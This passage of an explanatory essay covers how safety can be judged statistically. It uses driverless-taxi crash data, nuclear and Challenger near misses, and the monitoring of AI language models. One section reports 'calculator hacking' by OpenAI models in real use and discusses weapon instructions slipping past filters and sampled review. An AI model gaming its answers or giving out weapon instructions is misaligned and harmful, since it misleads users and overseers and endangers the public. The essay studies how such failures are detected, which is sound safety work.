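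Injuries are far more common than deaths, so the same calculation gives a much shorter distance. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet injures people no more often. Fleets passed that distance long ago, but they had injuries along the way.

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its crashes with those expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same parts of the same cities. The counts below follow from its published percentages.

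| Severity | Crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

All three differences are far too large to be due to chance. The intervals leave out random error in the human rates, which is small because people drove billions of miles in these cities. The intervals also leave out systematic differences in crash reporting. Waymo must report even minor crashes, while human drivers often do not call the police. Waymo corrects for this underreporting in the count of all injuries but not in the other two counts, which probably makes its record look slightly worse in those two.

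*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent check for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The researchers read reports on 977 incidents involving driverless and test vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo had 64 crashes that met this standard over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 0.32 times that of human drivers (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). Its rate of crashes with nonfatal injuries was 0.19 times the human rate (interval 0.11 to 0.32).

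The reduction in injuries is partly due to there being fewer people to hurt, since nobody was in the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes. This cannot explain the reduction in airbag deployments, because airbags work in an empty car too. The study had too little data for some kinds of crash. Waymo cars collided with three cyclists, which is 1.19 times the human rate, but the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. With more miles, Waymo now reports 86% fewer crashes that injure cyclists, and calls this difference statistically significant.

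### Why deaths are still too few to compare

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports two fatal crashes in about the first 127 million miles driven by Waymo's cars, neither of which Waymo directly caused. A researcher quoted in the article divides the crashes by the miles to get a death rate above the American average of about one per 80 million miles. But with only two crashes, the 95% interval runs from one fatal crash per 520 million miles to one per 18 million, so the true rate could be much lower or much higher than average.

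The comparison also mixes units. The American average counts deaths per mile driven by all vehicles, while Waymo's figure counts every fatal crash involving one of its cars. A crash between two human drivers adds one crash to the national total but involves two vehicles. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human-driven vehicles were involved in a fatal crash about once per 45 million miles on similar roads. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in 2.8 fatal crashes over 127 million miles. Waymo's two crashes therefore look slightly worse than average when compared with deaths per mile and slightly better when compared with crash involvements per mile, and the data are not enough to show which is true.

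Waymo's latest figures include three crashes that caused serious injury or death. This combined category shows a clear improvement, but deaths alone do not, and Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to test them separately. Its total is now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure assumed no deaths. A test that allowed two deaths would need about 578 million miles. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has long studied the safety of driverless cars, told Zipper that a clear comparison might take about 2 billion miles.

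Crash counts are hard to interpret because they include crashes that the deployed system may not have caused. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a turning Waymo, landed in the path of another car and died. In August 2026, CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported a death in Dallas, which Waymo's published comparison does not cover. If analysts leave out crashes that Waymo did not cause, they must also leave out crashes that the human drivers in the comparison did not cause, which is rarely easy to do with police data.

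### New software and failures of a whole fleet

Waymo's record combines many versions of its software. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates, because a bad update could suddenly make the cars dangerous. Waymo replies that it tests every major update, and that splitting the miles by version would leave too little data for a comparison.

How much a month of data can show about a new version depends on the severity of the crashes counted. Waymo's total rose from 170 million miles in December 2025 to 271 million in June 2026, or about 17 million a month. Human drivers would have about 27 airbag crashes in 17 million miles, while Waymo's average rate implies five, so a new version that drove like an average person would stand out within a month. Human drivers would also have about 3.6 crashes with serious injuries, so a month with none would be fairly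 good evidence that the new version was safer than human drivers. A month of data is almost useless for deaths, because human drivers would be involved in a fatal crash in only about one month in three.

Some failures do not show up in any count per mile. Apollo Go, a Chinese driverless-taxi service, announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million miles without human drivers. In early April, according to Understanding AI, its cars stopped all over Wuhan, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Many Waymos had also stopped in San Francisco during a power cut the previous December.

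A fleet that drives a million miles in a day provides a million miles of evidence about ordinary crashes, but only one day of evidence about an event that stops every car at once. If such an event can happen on any day, a year without one only bounds its rate at about three per year.

The definition of a crash can also exclude some of the harm a vehicle causes. In October 2025, a Waymo wrongly entered a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in a lane. Four vehicles got around it, but an SUV swerved and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people complained of back pain. No one hit the Waymo, and Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which its vehicle made no contact, because police data do not count such vehicles either. That makes the comparison fairer, but it excludes crashes like this one, which a car can cause by stopping in the wrong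 place without being hit.

### AI models in real use

Williams and colleagues made a similar comparison for OpenAI's language models. One of their forecasts was too low. In real traffic, calculator hacking occurred about once in 2,800 cases, 21 times as often as they had predicted.

A test could have missed this. Even a test of 3,000 requests that perfectly reproduced real use would have had a 35% chance of containing no cases. Real traffic exposes such an error quickly. At the true rate, 10,000 answers would contain 3.5 cases on average, with a 68% chance of at least three. If the prediction had been right, that chance would have been below 0.1%. At a million requests a day, the company's assistant would produce 10,000 answers in under 15 minutes.

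This speed depends on the failure being common and easy to recognise. The company cannot have people read 365 million answers. If it checked a random sample of one in 1,000 and found no violations among those 365,000 answers, the ceiling on the failure rate for the year would be one in 122,000. At that ceiling, the assistant could still have given users about 3,000 sets of weapon instructions. An automatic grader could read every answer, but like any other test, it could miss violations and raise false alarms.

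Model updates also shorten the record. If the company replaces its model every month, each version answers about 30 million requests, enough for a ceiling of one in ten million on the failure rate if graders check every answer and find no failures. The company gets that evidence just as it retires the version, too late to prevent any harm during that month of use.

Failures can be harder to detect in a chatbot than in a car. People in a car crash know it happened, but a chatbot's answer that helps someone make a weapon may look harmless, and the attack may come years later or not at all. A chatbot's log can therefore show no failures even after the system has contributed to a catastrophe.

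### When near misses can stand in for catastrophes

Near misses happen more often than catastrophes, so they can provide evidence sooner. If every catastrophe begins as a near miss, then

catastrophe rate = near-miss rate × chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe.

Analysts can count near misses, but they need another source for the chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe. After Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began estimating how likely each serious incident at a plant was to have ended in core damage. If 100 reactor-years produce ten incidents, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of core damage, the estimated rate is one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, even if none has occurred. Those chances come largely from fault trees, so the estimate can miss the same kinds of failure that the fault trees miss.

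For cars, the second number could come from human crashes. Teoh and colleagues' data contain one fatal crash involvement for every 68 with nonfatal injuries. At that ratio, Waymo's 14 injury crashes over 50 million miles would imply about one fatal crash per 240 million miles, or about half a fatal crash, on average, over 127 million miles. The chance of two or more would be about 10%, so two deaths neither confirm nor refute the method.

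The human ratio may not apply to Waymo's cars. They do not speed or drive drunk, which are among the main causes of death in human driving, so a typical injury crash might be less likely to kill. But driverless cars make mistakes that people seldom make, such as stopping on a freeway, and nobody knows how often those mistakes are fatal.

A near miss can show how a later accident could happen. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and operators cut back the emergency cooling because of a misleading gauge reading of the reactor's water level. The reactor was running at about 9% of full power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. Much the same thing happened at Three Mile Island 18 months later, but the outcome was worse because that reactor was near full power and the valve stayed open for more than two hours.

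Before the Challenger accident, NASA treated near misses as evidence of safety. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints. On one flight, the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in an experiment, and officials called this a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared it to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, which has no safety factor because the designers had not expected any crack.

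Officials also had a formula that predicted how deep the erosion would be, but the measurements it was based on differed from its curve by up to a factor of two in either direction. The officials also had not seen the worst conditions. A NASA paper, *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, attributes the accident immediately to the decision to launch in cold weather and more fundamentally to the risky design.

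Surviving a few near misses is weak evidence that the next one will be survived. If five flights had damaged seals and all returned safely, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability that such damage destroys a Shuttle would still be 45%. The safe returns are evidence only about what happens after damage occurs, and the repeated damage was itself evidence that the overall risk was high.

People can also remove near misses from the record by redefining failure. NASA first followed an aviation rule that counted any crack in an engine's turbine blade as a failure. About two-thirds of the blade sets that ran longer than a certain limit had cracks. NASA then counted only blades that broke completely, and by that definition no engine had failed. Feynman accepted that inspections might catch cracks in time, but only if cracks always grew slowly enough, and three long runs with cracked blades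 could not establish that they did.

The company could treat every violation that its filter blocks as a near miss. Suppose the filter blocks 198 sets of weapon instructions in a year, and tests show that it misses 1% of such instructions. The assistant then probably wrote about 200 sets, and about two reached users. This would be a serious warning, even if no user had reported anything. But if the filter blocked none, the company could not conclude that the risk was low. The first failure it recorded might still be a catastrophe, because a kind of request that gets past both the assistant and the filter would leave no near misses in the log.
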